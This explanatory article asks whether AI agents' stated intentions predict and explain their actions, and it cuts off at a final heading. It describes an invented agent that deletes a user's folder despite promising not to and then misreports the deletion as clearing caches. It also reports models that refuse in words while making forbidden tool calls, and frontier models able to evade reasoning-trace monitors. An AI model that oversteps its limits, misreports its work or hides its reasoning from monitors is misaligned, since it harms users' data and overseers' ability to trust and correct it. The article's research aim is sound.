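# Does acting in the world change what an AI model's stated intentions reveal?

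## What counts as a stated intention, and how it is compared with an action

A stated intention is anything an AI model says, asked or unasked, about what it will do or why it is about to do it. The models are mostly large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to continue a text piece by piece, and that companies train further to hold conversations and follow instructions. For some years these models could do little except write, but many can now run commands on a computer, send messages or move a robot's arm. A model's own words are often the earliest evidence its supervisors have of what it will do. Two questions about a stated intention are whether it predicts the action and whether it gives the true reason for it. The answers can differ, and either may change once the model can act in the world instead of only describing what it would do.

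*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses terms such as belief, preference and commitment as operational descriptions of measured behaviour and internal representations. "Intention" can be used in the same sense here, without implying anything about an inner life.

### Five kinds of statement in one job

In an invented case, a company's server is running out of disk space, and an administrator asks an agent to free 20 gigabytes. The agent is a language model that takes actions in a loop, seeing the result of each before choosing the next. Some days earlier, in a separate conversation, the administrator had asked the model how it treats other people's data, and it answered that it never deletes user files. Now it writes a plan to empty the temporary folder, compress the old logs and leave the users' own folders alone. Those steps free 9 gigabytes. The agent then writes that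 it is still 11 gigabytes short, and that a 14-gigabyte folder called "renders" in one user's directory is probably leftover material because nobody has opened it since March. It says it will delete "renders" and issues the command. It then reports that it freed 23 gigabytes by clearing temporary files and old caches.

The answer from the earlier conversation is a general description of what the model tends to do, given without any knowledge of this disk. The plan is a promise about one job. The passage about March and the missing 11 gigabytes belongs to the reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer or action (many papers call it the chain of thought). The sentence naming "renders" is an explicit decision just before the act. The closing message is a later report and, strictly, no longer an intention, but it is often the only account a busy supervisor reads, and it can be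 wrong about both what the model did and why. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, calls for evidence from outside the model's narrative before anyone counts a task as done, which here means checking the contents of the disk.

A single deletion thus contradicts the agent's self-description and plan, agrees with its trace and decision, and fits badly with its report, which called somebody's renders "old caches". Whether the agent does what it says therefore depends on which statement is meant. It also depends on timing, because very little can happen between "I will delete this folder" and the command that deletes it, whereas what an agent learns while carrying out a plan can lead it to change the plan.

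### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model produces only text. "The model never runs anything," as Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* puts it. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, carries out the actions. The harness gives the model a written description of the available tools and how to request them. If the model's output contains a tool call, a structured command such as a database query or a file deletion, the harness extracts the command and executes it. In an example from the programmer Willison's *How coding agents work*, the model responds to a question about the weather by writing a short marked-up request containing a function name and a city. The harness then runs the function and puts the temperature into the next prompt.

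Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the full cycle. The model receives the request, the tool definitions and the conversation so far, then replies with text, tool calls or both. The software runs the calls and returns the results to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call, and that reply serves as the final report. In the documentation's example, a developer asks the model to fix failing tests. The model runs the tests, reads the relevant files, edits one, runs the tests again and then writes that they all pass. Developers can also require approval for particular tools. When they deny a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result and typically tries another approach.

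The model therefore produces its statement and its tool call through the same process, as adjacent text, and nothing in that process forces them to agree. The harness will execute a permitted delete command even if the model has just said it would not delete anything. Willison also points out that language models are stateless, so the harness has to replay the conversation to them each time. When the agent in the example picks "renders", its plan is therefore part of the text it is continuing. Its self-description from days before is absent unless someone has pasted it in, and any connection between that self-description and the deletion has to come from what the model learned in training.

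### From images and words to movement

A vision-language-action model takes in images and instructions and outputs movements for a robot or vehicle. The term comes from Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*. They started with models that answer questions about pictures and trained them to also answer what action a robot should take to carry out an instruction. Each answer is a command that specifies whether to stop, how far to move the robot's hand along three axes and turn it about three axes, and how wide to open the gripper. The researchers divided the range of each continuous quantity into 256 equal steps, so a command is a short string of whole numbers. The model outputs this string the same way it outputs words, software converts it into motion, and a new camera image starts the next round. The largest version ran at one to three rounds a second.

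Most newer designs use a separate component to generate movement. *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) describes how the part that handles images and language passes its internal features to an "action expert", which generates continuous motion without using tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes. In such a design, a sentence the model writes may play no part in producing the movement.

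Some robots are designed to use separate models for planning and acting. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes one such system. Asked to pack a suitcase for London, the planning model looks up the weather and issues steps in ordinary language, such as putting the rain jacket into the luggage. It calls the action model as a tool. The action model splits each step into segments of a few seconds and can write thoughts like "move the gripper to the left", which it adds to its own input before emitting a movement. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a similar division in the successor system, where one model plans and talks to people and another converts vision and language into motor control. A robot of this type can state an intention through one model and move through the other, so a mismatch may be a failure of hand-over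 between them, which could not happen in the disk example. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), a Google DeepMind model card, lists numerical robot actions as its model's only output, so that model states no intentions and an observer has to judge it by its movements.

### Gap, consistency and faithfulness

A say-do gap is a case in which a model's action contradicts its stated intention. The term also refers to the share of cases in which this happens. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) measure it in three steps. Before showing the model any scenario, they ask how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. They then present a scenario, let the model choose, and push back on its choice. Finally, a second model rates the opening commitment from 1 to 5, and they count a gap when the commitment scored at least 4 and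 the final choice broke the rule.

Other researchers apply the phrase to other statements. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as a refusal or ethical objection in the text alongside a harmful tool call. *CURA* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer through its screen, defines it for single steps, as when an agent announces a change of strategy and then repeats one of its previous three actions. These definitions measure different things, so percentages based on them are not directly comparable.

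Classifying the action takes care as well. Bonás and colleagues gave their models deliberately generic tools, because a function that filters job applicants is harmless when it filters by qualification and a violation when it filters by gender. A model may also call a tool to alert the compliance department. The researchers therefore check in turn whether the model made any call, whether the call did more than read data, whether it had substantive content, and whether a judge who sees the request, the text and the call together finds the action harmful. In the disk example, too, the agent broke its promise through the path it gave the delete command. It would have kept the promise if it had used the same command with the path of the temporary folder.

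Statement-action consistency is agreement between what the model said and what it did. Faithfulness is a stronger requirement, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A reasoning trace is faithful to the degree that it reflects the process that produced the action.

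The deletion of "renders" shows that an agent can correctly predict its own action and still give a false reason for it. Suppose the agent picks whichever folder is largest, regardless of when it was last used. The announcement "I will delete renders" predicts the act perfectly. The stated reason, that nobody had opened the folder since March, may be true of the folder, but it is not why the agent chose it. The administrator could find this out by running the job again with only the last-opened date changed, to yesterday. If the agent still deletes the folder, and now explains that its contents are easy to regenerate, then the date did not determine the first choice.

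That is why *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) treats consistency within a trace, and between trace and movement, as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Checking consistency can rule out some unfaithful traces, but it doesn't establish what computation lies behind the rest. *RFEval* (2026) adds a causal condition, that interfering with the reasoning must affect what follows. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, distinguish faithfulness from validity, which is whether the steps themselves are sound. An agent could rely on the March date exactly as it wrote, and the date could still be a poor guide to whether anyone needs the files.

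Intent legibility is how easily an observer can tell what a system is going to do and what it is aiming at. Roboticists call motion "legible" when it lets a bystander infer the goal quickly and confidently, and *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) follows this usage. Actions can also make intent legible without words. Someone who watched the disk agent sort every folder by size before each deletion might guess its real criterion without reading its reasoning. The observer is often a monitor, a person or second model that reads an agent's trace, its actions or both and judges what the agent is doing. A monitor can succeed with an unfaithful trace if the trace still reveals the act, so *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats monitorability, faithfulness and agreement between thought and response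 as separate properties.

### One hundred promises

Predictive value is how much better one can forecast the action after reading the statement than without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give it a form that is easy to compute. A second model sees a question and the first model's answer, and has to guess how the first model will answer a slightly different question. It guesses once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The difference in accuracy is the gain. Because a forecaster who is already right most of the time has little room to improve, they divide by that room:

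(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

A result of 1 means that the explanation makes the forecast perfect, 0 that it adds nothing, and a negative number that it makes the forecast worse. Asking about a related question, instead of the one already answered, exposes false reasons. For example, a reader who believed the remark about March would wrongly expect the agent to spare a large folder in daily use.

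The same arithmetic applies to promises. If a model does the disk job 100 times, promises every time to leave user files alone, and deletes some in 6 runs, its say-do gap is only 6%. But the promise is the same in every run, so it doesn't help predict which 6 will go wrong. Someone who knows the model's record and never reads the promise will forecast compliance every time and be right in 94 runs. Someone who reads the promise will make the same forecasts, so the gain from reading it is zero. Kang and colleagues call a check of this kind "structurally uninformative" when every model reaches the top of the scale.

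Two other invented models also delete user files in 6 runs out of 100, but sometimes, instead of making the promise, they warn that they may have to touch user files.

| | Always promises | Warns in 8 runs | Warns in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions after a promise | 6 of 100 | 1 of 92 | 1 of 80 |
| Deletions after a warning | none possible | 5 of 8 | 5 of 20 |
| Say-do gap, share of all runs | 6% | 1% | 1% |
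| Correct forecasts without the statement | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Correct forecasts with the statement | 94 | 96 | 94 |

With the model that warns in 8 runs, a reader who forecasts a deletion after each warning gets 96 runs right. That removes 2 of the 6 errors, a normalised gain of one third. With the model that warns in 20 runs, a reader who must answer yes or no gains nothing, because compliance is still more likely than deletion even after a warning. The measure therefore misses a difference that matters to any administrator: the risk of deletion is 25% after a warning and just over 1% after a promise. Where violations are rare, probability forecasts preserve information that a count of right and wrong guesses loses.

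Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, prove the general rule for reasoning traces. An ideal reader's gain in accuracy from a trace lies between 0 and √(2I), where I is the information the trace carries about some feature of the output beyond what the prompt already carries. If a statement is identical in every run, I is zero and so is the gain. An ideal reader never loses accuracy by reading the trace, because it knows how much weight each statement deserves, but real readers can, which is how Mayne and colleagues' scores can be negative.

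The predictive value of a stated intention depends on what is being compared. If a model makes the same promise in every run and its record is already known, the promise doesn't help distinguish one run from another. It might still help someone choose between models, if other models declined to make the promise and behaved worse.

### What a fair test holds fixed

To learn whether acting changes what stated intentions reveal, an experimenter has to keep the model, the task and the kind of statement the same and vary only whether the model can act. In the disk case, both versions of the experiment would use the same request and list of folders, and both would ask the model for a promise before the first step. In one version, the model would then only write down which folders it would remove. In the other, it would issue the commands and see the results. The experimenter would compare how much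 the promise improves a forecast of the chosen folders in each version. Comparing a chatbot's self-descriptions with a coding agent's reasoning traces would change the kind of statement, and probably the model and the task as well, so any difference between them could not be attributed to acting.

Giving a model a delete tool also adds instructions, a command format and a stream of results. Zhu and Cai treat the thing under test as a configured system made up of the model, the harness, the environment and the person or institution that delegates the work. They note that different commands or a different feedback format can alter outcomes even when the model stays the same. A careful experimenter keeps the remaining instructions identical, and might add an intermediate version in which the model writes the full command but is told that nobody will run it. The deletion need not be real in any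 version. Bonás and colleagues return simulated results to their models' calls, and a simulated deletion looks the same to the model as a real one unless something in the text reveals the simulation.

An agent may depart from its stated intention for a good reason, because the results of its actions give it new information. For example, it may drop its plan after finding the temporary folder empty, which a model without tools would never discover. A test can limit this difference by giving both versions the same facts at the start, or by taking the statement equally close to the choice in each. It should also account for chance, since a model can choose differently on identical input. Kang and colleagues, whose experiment changes only the model, run each configuration twice in fresh sessions and count a difference only when it exceeds the variation between those two runs.

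Such a test should report the gap and the predictive value together. Suppose the model promises compliance in all 100 runs of each version, and breaks its promise in 6 runs when it only writes and in 30 when it has the tool. The say-do gap is five times as large with the tool. But because the model makes the promise in every run, the promise has no predictive value in either version, so the tool has changed the model's conduct without changing what its promise reveals.

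## Reasons to expect that acting would help or hurt

Agents usually work on longer tasks than chatbots, see the results of what they do, and can cause damage. These differences could make an agent's stated intentions more revealing or less. Most of the arguments on either side concern how much the agent's actions depend on what it says, which we can express precisely with some probability notation.

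### Two routes from a situation to an action

A self-driving car's model might receive camera images, write a short reasoning trace and then output a path to follow. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues write this behaviour as a product:

p(trace, action | observation) = p(trace | observation) × p(action | trace, observation)

The model writes a trace given the images, then chooses an action given both the trace and the images. By the chain rule of probability, this description fits any model that writes before it acts. Because the images are also an input to the second step, they can influence the action directly, which lets the model bypass its own trace.

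Chatbots have the same bypass. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives an equivalent formula for question answering, in which the answer depends on both the written steps and the original question. Acting therefore doesn't create the bypass, but it might change how much a model relies on it.

Foutter and colleagues compare this with an ideal that has no direct path. Their trace has three stages: a description of the scene, a justification for a move, and a decision such as "keep lane" or "turn right". In the ideal, each stage depends only on the one before it:

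p(trace, action | observation) = p(description | observation) × p(justification | description) × p(decision | justification) × p(action | decision)

If a fallen tree blocks the lane, such a model gives a reason for changing lanes, writes that it will change lanes because of that reason, and then changes lanes because it wrote that it would. Taken literally, this standard is too strict for a usable car. "Turn right" doesn't specify the curve of the road, so the model has to consult the images again to steer. A more realistic standard would let the model use the images to work out the details of a right turn, but not to switch to a different manoeuvre.

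An experimenter can test for the direct path by overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" and letting the model continue. If the action depends on the trace, the car turns. If the car stays in its lane, the images have overridden the words. Foutter and colleagues call a model mechanistically faithful if an edit at any stage carries through to the action as the strict chain requires. For an edit to the decision, this means:

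p(action | do(decision = "turn right"), observation, earlier stages) = p(action | decision = "turn right")

The "do" means that the experimenter set the decision by hand. Because the researchers consider such interventions generally impractical as a training target, they also define a behavioural form of faithfulness, which a judge can assess from ordinary traces and actions. The judge checks five pairs for consistency: images and description, description and justification, justification and decision, decision and path, and justification and path. The last pair catches a path that fits the name of the manoeuvre but not the reason for it. Each pair scores 1 or 0, and the trace's score is the product of the five, so one inconsistency makes it 0.

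### Why full consistency is not enough

The researchers offer a proof, taking each pair of stages in turn, that every trace scores 1 if the judge never errs and the model is mechanistically faithful. In the strict chain, the model generates each stage from its neighbour, so neighbouring stages fit together. Stages further apart, such as the justification and the path, are connected only through the stages between them, so everything relevant in the later one can be traced back to the earlier one. All five pairs therefore score 1, so a trace with an inconsistency did not come from a mechanistically faithful model.

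A model's action can match its stated decision even if the decision didn't cause the action. Two self-driving cars could both write "turn right" and then turn right, but in one the written decision produces the path, while in the other the images produce the words and the path separately. Both cars would get a perfect score for matching their words to their actions, and only an intervention could tell them apart. If someone changes the written decision to "keep lane", the first car goes straight and the second still turns.

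The proof that consistency is necessary also has a weak point. It assumes that when a model generates one stage from another, the two make sense together. But a model can reason badly and still act on that reasoning. A car that reliably turned left after writing "turn right" would fail the consistency check even though its words entirely determined its direction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, list four conditions for a faithful trace: the steps matter to the answer, the answer depends on them, they include every critical cause, and they are sound. They qualify the last condition because a model can reason incorrectly. An inconsistency is therefore good evidence of a bypass only if the model otherwise reasons competently.

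A bypass harms prediction less than it harms explanation. Even if the car's driving doesn't depend on its trace, the trace still predicts the turn as long as the images separately lead to the same manoeuvre in both. The prediction fails when the two disagree, which seems most likely in situations unlike the training data, where the model has had little training in making them agree. Those are also the situations in which a supervisor most needs to know what the car will do.

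### Three reasons why acting might help

The necessity argument is based on the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer produces each token by passing information upward through a fixed stack of layers. The lower layers can work further on a result from the upper layers only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps must pass through the trace, which serves as working memory. It adds that people can normally understand the trace, because models learn from human text to use words much as people do. On this view, an agent planning a complicated database migration has to write out its real plan, even if its supervisors would disapprove.

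Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this into a measurement. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can perform without passing through a readable step. It counts only operations that must follow one another, since a transformer can do a great deal side by side. For the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, they calculate an upper bound of

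11,322 + 20 × log₂(T)

where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to a limit of more than 11,000, so a longer task gives the model hardly any more room for hidden reasoning. Each written token, by contrast, gives it another pass through all its layers. The researchers also cite a result from complexity theory: under widely believed conjectures, shallow computations cannot solve the general problem of planning when the outcomes of actions are uncertain. Agents often face problems of that kind.

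A model doesn't need to write out its reasoning when a task is easy for it. The disk-cleaning agent, for example, needs very little reasoning to pick the largest folder. In METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), models almost always wrote out their reasoning about clues they couldn't decipher without doing so, but often didn't mention easy clues. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous actions require little reasoning, and that even on a hard task the trace may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning. For example, an agent might have to write out fifty steps of a migration but still decide to skip the backup without mentioning it.

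More tasks become easy as models improve. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, found that models that predict text better also reason better without a written trace, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. This has happened without a dramatic increase in opaque serial depth, which limits how long a hidden chain of reasoning can be. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that a version of this measure has grown slowly across models with public weights. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A better model can accomplish more within the same depth.

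New designs could raise the limit. Sheffield and colleagues warn that it would be much higher for models that feed their internal states back into themselves without first turning them into words. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that a lasting memory that people cannot read would remove the limit entirely. This is a serious concern for agents that carry notes from one job to the next. Low depth doesn't guarantee a readable trace either, because Sheffield and colleagues' measure deliberately ignores ordinary later training, even if that training makes the text illegible.

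Even where the necessity argument holds, it depends on how hard the task is, not on whether the model acts. If a model gets the same problem with and without tools, and the problem takes equally long reasoning both times, the traces should be equally informative under this argument. Acting would help only to the extent that people give agents harder tasks.

Stated intentions may also reveal more when an agent is acting, because a plan in its context becomes part of the input to every later step. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes evidence that models use their written steps as external memory, retrieving and updating intermediate results. A plan that the agent can still read should therefore predict its actions better than a self-description from a separate conversation.

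But the agent may ignore the plan. The same survey describes an experiment that replaced meaningful reasoning with filler such as dots. The filler still gave the model extra computation, so a benefit from writing doesn't prove that the model uses what it wrote. Nwadike and colleagues cite earlier research in which answers could stay the same after experimenters paraphrased the stated reasoning, cut it short or inserted errors. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without mentioning the change. Ignoring its own text helped the model here, but a model might also ignore a promise it has written.

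Despite these results, written reasoning may still affect what a model does. Nwadike and colleagues also report an objection by Zaman and Srivastava (2025), who argue that many tests of faithfulness confuse whether the reasoning contributes to the computation with whether it describes the computation completely. A plan can guide an agent's choice even if it omits some of what influenced that choice.

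The last reason to expect that acting helps is that an agent sees the results of its actions. A chatbot can claim that a temporary folder holds 20 gigabytes, and nothing in the conversation will contradict it. An agent that empties the folder and recovers only 9 gigabytes has the correct figure when it writes its next statement. That statement should then be a better guide to what the agent does next, although the correction may also lead it to abandon its original plan.

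This kind of correction applies to facts about the world but hardly at all to reasons. No command output will show whether the agent chose "renders" for its size or for the date someone last opened it. Success can also hide bad reasoning. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent correctly identifies the book series "Animorphs", but does so through an unverified guess that presupposes the answer. Because the answer is right, nothing prompts the agent to reconsider.

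### Four reasons why acting might hurt

Text and tool calls are different kinds of output, and developers may train them separately. In the notation above, training on conversations could change p(trace | observation) while leaving p(action | trace, observation) largely unchanged. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for its Claude 4 models' misconduct in simulated agent scenarios. It had trained them for good behaviour mostly on ordinary chat, without tool use, and concluded that this was enough for chat but not for agents. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports that all six models tested refused requests in words while making the forbidden tool calls. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) provides some evidence of an internal cause, reporting that the signal behind chat refusals was weaker during action selection in four of five models.

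However, the separation is only partial. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven small models a tool for fetching web pages and asked them to use particular pages for harmful tasks. When the models called the tool, they also wrote a refusal 33.6% of the time. The researchers then trained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with normal answers. None of the examples contained a tool call. The rate of calls on harmful requests still fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points in three models, which continued to use the tool for harmless requests. In the other four, the training disrupted ordinary tool use to varying degrees, so their results give little evidence about whether training on written refusals changes tool use. With one training run per model, this is pilot evidence, but it counts against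 the idea that training on words never changes actions.

Training that rewards only outcomes is another concern. Korbak and colleagues explain that such training shapes a model's reasoning trace only to the extent that the trace contributes to the rewarded result. Foutter and colleagues suggest that a driving model trained to follow a better path might learn to do so without relying on its trace. Developers can automatically score the outcomes of many agent tasks, such as whether a program passes its tests, so this kind of training is an obvious choice for these tasks.

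Yet the same lack of supervision is one of the main reasons to read traces. If developers penalise bad intentions in a model's final answers but not in its reasoning, the reasoning can still reveal them. Rewarding traces for looking good could remove that evidence without changing what the model does. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) try to avoid this by rewarding a trace for how much information it carries about the model's own output, whatever that output is. Agreement between traces and outputs increased in all their settings. Greater agreement alone could not rule out a bypass, but the traces also became more relevant to the final answers.

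An agent's plans can also drift over a long task. Yuan and colleagues point out that a chatbot's reasoning is often disposable, whereas an agent stores its conclusions in memory and reuses them. If the disk agent guesses that "renders" is leftover material and makes a note of it, it may treat the guess as fact the next day. Yuan and colleagues call a step unfaithful if the evidence available at the time does not support it, which is closer to a test of validity than of faithfulness.

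Small chances of abandoning a plan add up over a long job. If an agent has a 1% chance of abandoning its plan at each step, independently of the other steps, it will have done so in about 5% of five-step jobs and 63% of hundred-step jobs (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real steps are not independent, and an agent that rereads its plan may return to it. Still, a longer job should make the opening plan less reliable and, by the necessity argument, make the reasoning written along the way more informative.

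Finally, acting raises the stakes, which may give a model a motive to justify itself or mislead. If an agent announces that it will delete something, someone may stop it, whereas describing a deletion in a chat has no consequences. A model may also have learned to finish the job and leave out any admission of wrongdoing, if training rewarded finished jobs and penalised such admissions. Korbak and colleagues mention that future models may have incentives to hide their reasoning, for example if they learn that someone is monitoring it.

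A motive matters only if the model can act on it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that frontier models had little control over their reasoning traces. That finding has become less reassuring since OpenAI concluded, in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, that models of this class could evade its trace monitors under adversarial conditions. OpenAI saw no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, which suggests the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. These findings come mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they are evidence of ability, not motive. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, to violate security and safety restrictions.

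A model can give a false justification without intending to mislead. Barez and colleagues describe a model that received a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. It worked backwards from the answer and invented a calculation to reach it. This happened in ordinary question answering, with nothing at stake, so a false reason from an agent is not by itself evidence that higher stakes made it dishonest.

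### What each argument predicts

A comparison that changes only whether the model has tools would mainly test the arguments about separate outputs and higher stakes. The other arguments depend on the length of the task, the model's training, or what the agent can read while it works, so testing them requires varying those too.

| Argument | Prediction | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Traces reveal more on tasks that need long reasoning, with or without tools | Easy tasks, and easy decisions within hard tasks |
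| Plan in context | A plan the agent can still read predicts better than a self-description from elsewhere | The model may ignore its own text |
| Correction by results | The latest statement becomes more accurate, while the original plan may become outdated | Results rarely expose false reasons |
| Separate outputs | The say-do gap is wider when the model has tools | Training on text sometimes carries over to tool calls |
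| Outcome-only rewards | Traces and actions can come apart as this training increases | Traces may stay candid because nobody penalises candour |
| Drift | Opening plans predict less well as the number of steps grows | The agent may reread the plan or check its beliefs |
| Higher stakes | Statements mislead more often when honesty would get the action stopped | The model may lack the motive, or enough control over its trace |

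## Asking a model in advance what it would do

The simplest way to forecast a model's behaviour is to ask it. Most researchers who have checked the answers gave the model a written scenario and recorded which option it picked, so the behaviour they measured was also text. Their results show how well a model's general statements predict its choices in particular cases when it has no tools.

### Deeds on paper

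*Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Words and Deeds Consistency Test, a set of 1,225 pairs of two-option questions. The "word" question in each pair asks for a belief, for example whether children should learn to compete or to co-operate. The "deed" question puts the model in a situation where that belief matters, in this case as a summer camp counsellor choosing between an individual obstacle race and a team challenge. A model is consistent on a pair if it picks the matching options. GPT-4 wrote the deed questions, and two graduate students checked them and rewrote about 15%.

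GPT-4 Turbo matched on 76% of pairs, Llama-3-70B-Instruct on 73%, GPT-3.5 Turbo on 66% and Llama-2-7B-Chat on 49%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the mismatches have little to do with a model failing to do what it said it would. In one pair about economics, the word question asks whether GDP counts final or intermediate goods, and the deed question asks for a calculation involving a car and its tyres. A model that knows the definition but gets the calculation wrong has failed to apply what it knows.

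Matches can be misleading too. GPT-4 Turbo did best on pairs about ethics, matching on 84% of them, but these questions have a right answer. A model that independently picked the ethical option 90% of the time in each kind of question would still match on 82% of pairs.

Xu and colleagues argue that the further training companies give their models widens the gap. Their match rates don't clearly support this. After that training, the rate rose from 67% to 73% for Llama-3-70B and fell from 65% to 54% for ChatGLM3-6B. They rely on a second score, which compares the probabilities a model gives to the options in the two questions and equals 1 when they are identical. For Mistral-7B, this score fell from 0.97 to 0.73. Before the extra training, the model had hardly any preference in either question, so its picks were close to random. Afterwards its preferences were firmer and sometimes conflicted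 between the two questions.

To find out whether words and deeds depend on the same underlying beliefs, Xu and colleagues trained four small models to reverse their original answers to questions testing one, then asked them questions testing the other. The models were the versions of Mistral-7B and ChatGLM3-6B before and after conversational training. The questions covered only opinions and personal values, where neither answer is wrong. The models readily changed the answers they were trained on, but the corresponding answers to the other kind of question changed much less often, and a substantial share moved in the opposite direction. Training a model to say something different was therefore an unreliable way to change what it chose, and vice versa.

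Researchers can strengthen the link between a model's stated beliefs and its choices, though. When they expanded the training data with automatically generated situations that matched each belief, Mistral-7B-Instruct's consistency reached 86%, compared with 71% when they only repeated the original questions. Asking models to state the relevant belief just before choosing helped much less, raising GPT-4's consistency from 76% to 79% but lowering ChatGLM3-6B's from 54% to 48%.

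Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested a wider range of values and settings. They combined 56 values from a standard psychological theory, such as loyalty and social power, with 12 countries and 11 topics, such as work and religion. For each of the 7,392 combinations, they generated one action that expresses the value and one that rejects it. Seven models rated how far they agreed with each value in each setting, and separately chose between the two actions. The choice contradicted the rating in 14% to 19% of cases.

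The gap looks much larger on the paper's main score, F1, where 1 is perfect. Scores range from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. But F1 only gives credit for correctly matched rejections, and the models rejected few values. Shen and colleagues estimate that random answers would score about 0.3.

We can roughly estimate from the published figures how much GPT-4o-mini's ratings help a forecaster. The ratings matched its choices 84.5% of the time, but the model chose the action expressing the value in about 84% of cases, so always predicting that action would be about as accurate. The ratings are still informative, because GPT-4o-mini chose the action rejecting the value in about 7% of cases after agreeing with the value and in about half after disagreeing with it. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, as with the invented model that gives 20 warnings.

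Some of the mismatches may also come from the labels. Human raters with relevant cultural backgrounds judged 88% of the sampled actions correct, so the error rate of 12% is not far below the gap. For example, one action set in an Indian workplace is labelled "social power" and involves making decisions for the team, delegating tasks and holding everyone to deadlines. A model could disapprove of seeking power and still think a manager should do these things.

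Even with perfect labels, choosing an option in a written scenario is weak evidence of how a model would act. The model sees both courses of action written out, whereas an agent has to come up with its own. It may be answering for the camp counsellor, or advising one, instead of showing what it would do itself. It also has to pick one of two options, though an agent could ask a question, wait or do a bit of both. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that forced choices and single responses may oversimplify real decisions. The model also gives its choice as an ordinary chat answer, so a model that refuses in words while making a forbidden tool call could get a perfect score on these tests.

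### A test of self-knowledge

A model might predict its own behaviour correctly without knowing anything specific to itself. If it says that it gives in to pushy users more often on legal questions than on arithmetic, it could be right simply because most models do. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) designed the study in *Strangers to Themselves* to separate self-knowledge from general knowledge about models. They measured how models behaved in nine evaluations, collected forecasts of that behaviour by fifteen methods, and compared questions about the model itself with the same questions about AI in general.

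For example, they test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by having the model answer an exam question and the user then insist that a different answer is correct. They measure how often the model abandons a correct answer in each exam subject, ask the model to predict these rates, and calculate the correlation, r, between the predicted and measured rates. An r of 1 would mean that the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the behaviour, and an r of 0 that the two are unrelated. Squaring r gives the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so an r of 0.24 means they account for only about 6%.

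This score measures whether a model predicts more misbehavior on the subjects where it misbehaves more. A model that predicts 0% for every subject therefore scores zero. The score doesn't measure whether predictions are too high or too low overall, and the researchers record overestimates and underestimates separately.

The researchers tested nine models from six companies. Six were small or mid-sized, and the other three, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were each tested with and without written reasoning, making twelve entries in total. Some forecasting methods give the model only a description of the situation, others add its measured record in other situations, and others show it the exact questions the researchers used to measure its behaviour. In most methods, the model estimates how often it would act in a certain way, but in some it chooses which of two situations would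 make it more likely to act that way.

If a model has special knowledge of itself, its predictions about its own behavior should be more accurate than predictions made without that knowledge. Several controls test this. One replaces "you" in the question with "capable AI agents in general". Another uses other models' predictions about themselves, and a third uses other models' actual behavior.

Measured rates are uncertain because they come from a limited number of runs. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated the highest correlation a perfect forecaster could achieve, and dropped cases where the behaviour was too noisy or never varied. They chose the settings for each method on one part of the data and wrote down 13 expectations before scoring the rest. Nine of the expectations held, one held partly and three failed.

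### What the models knew

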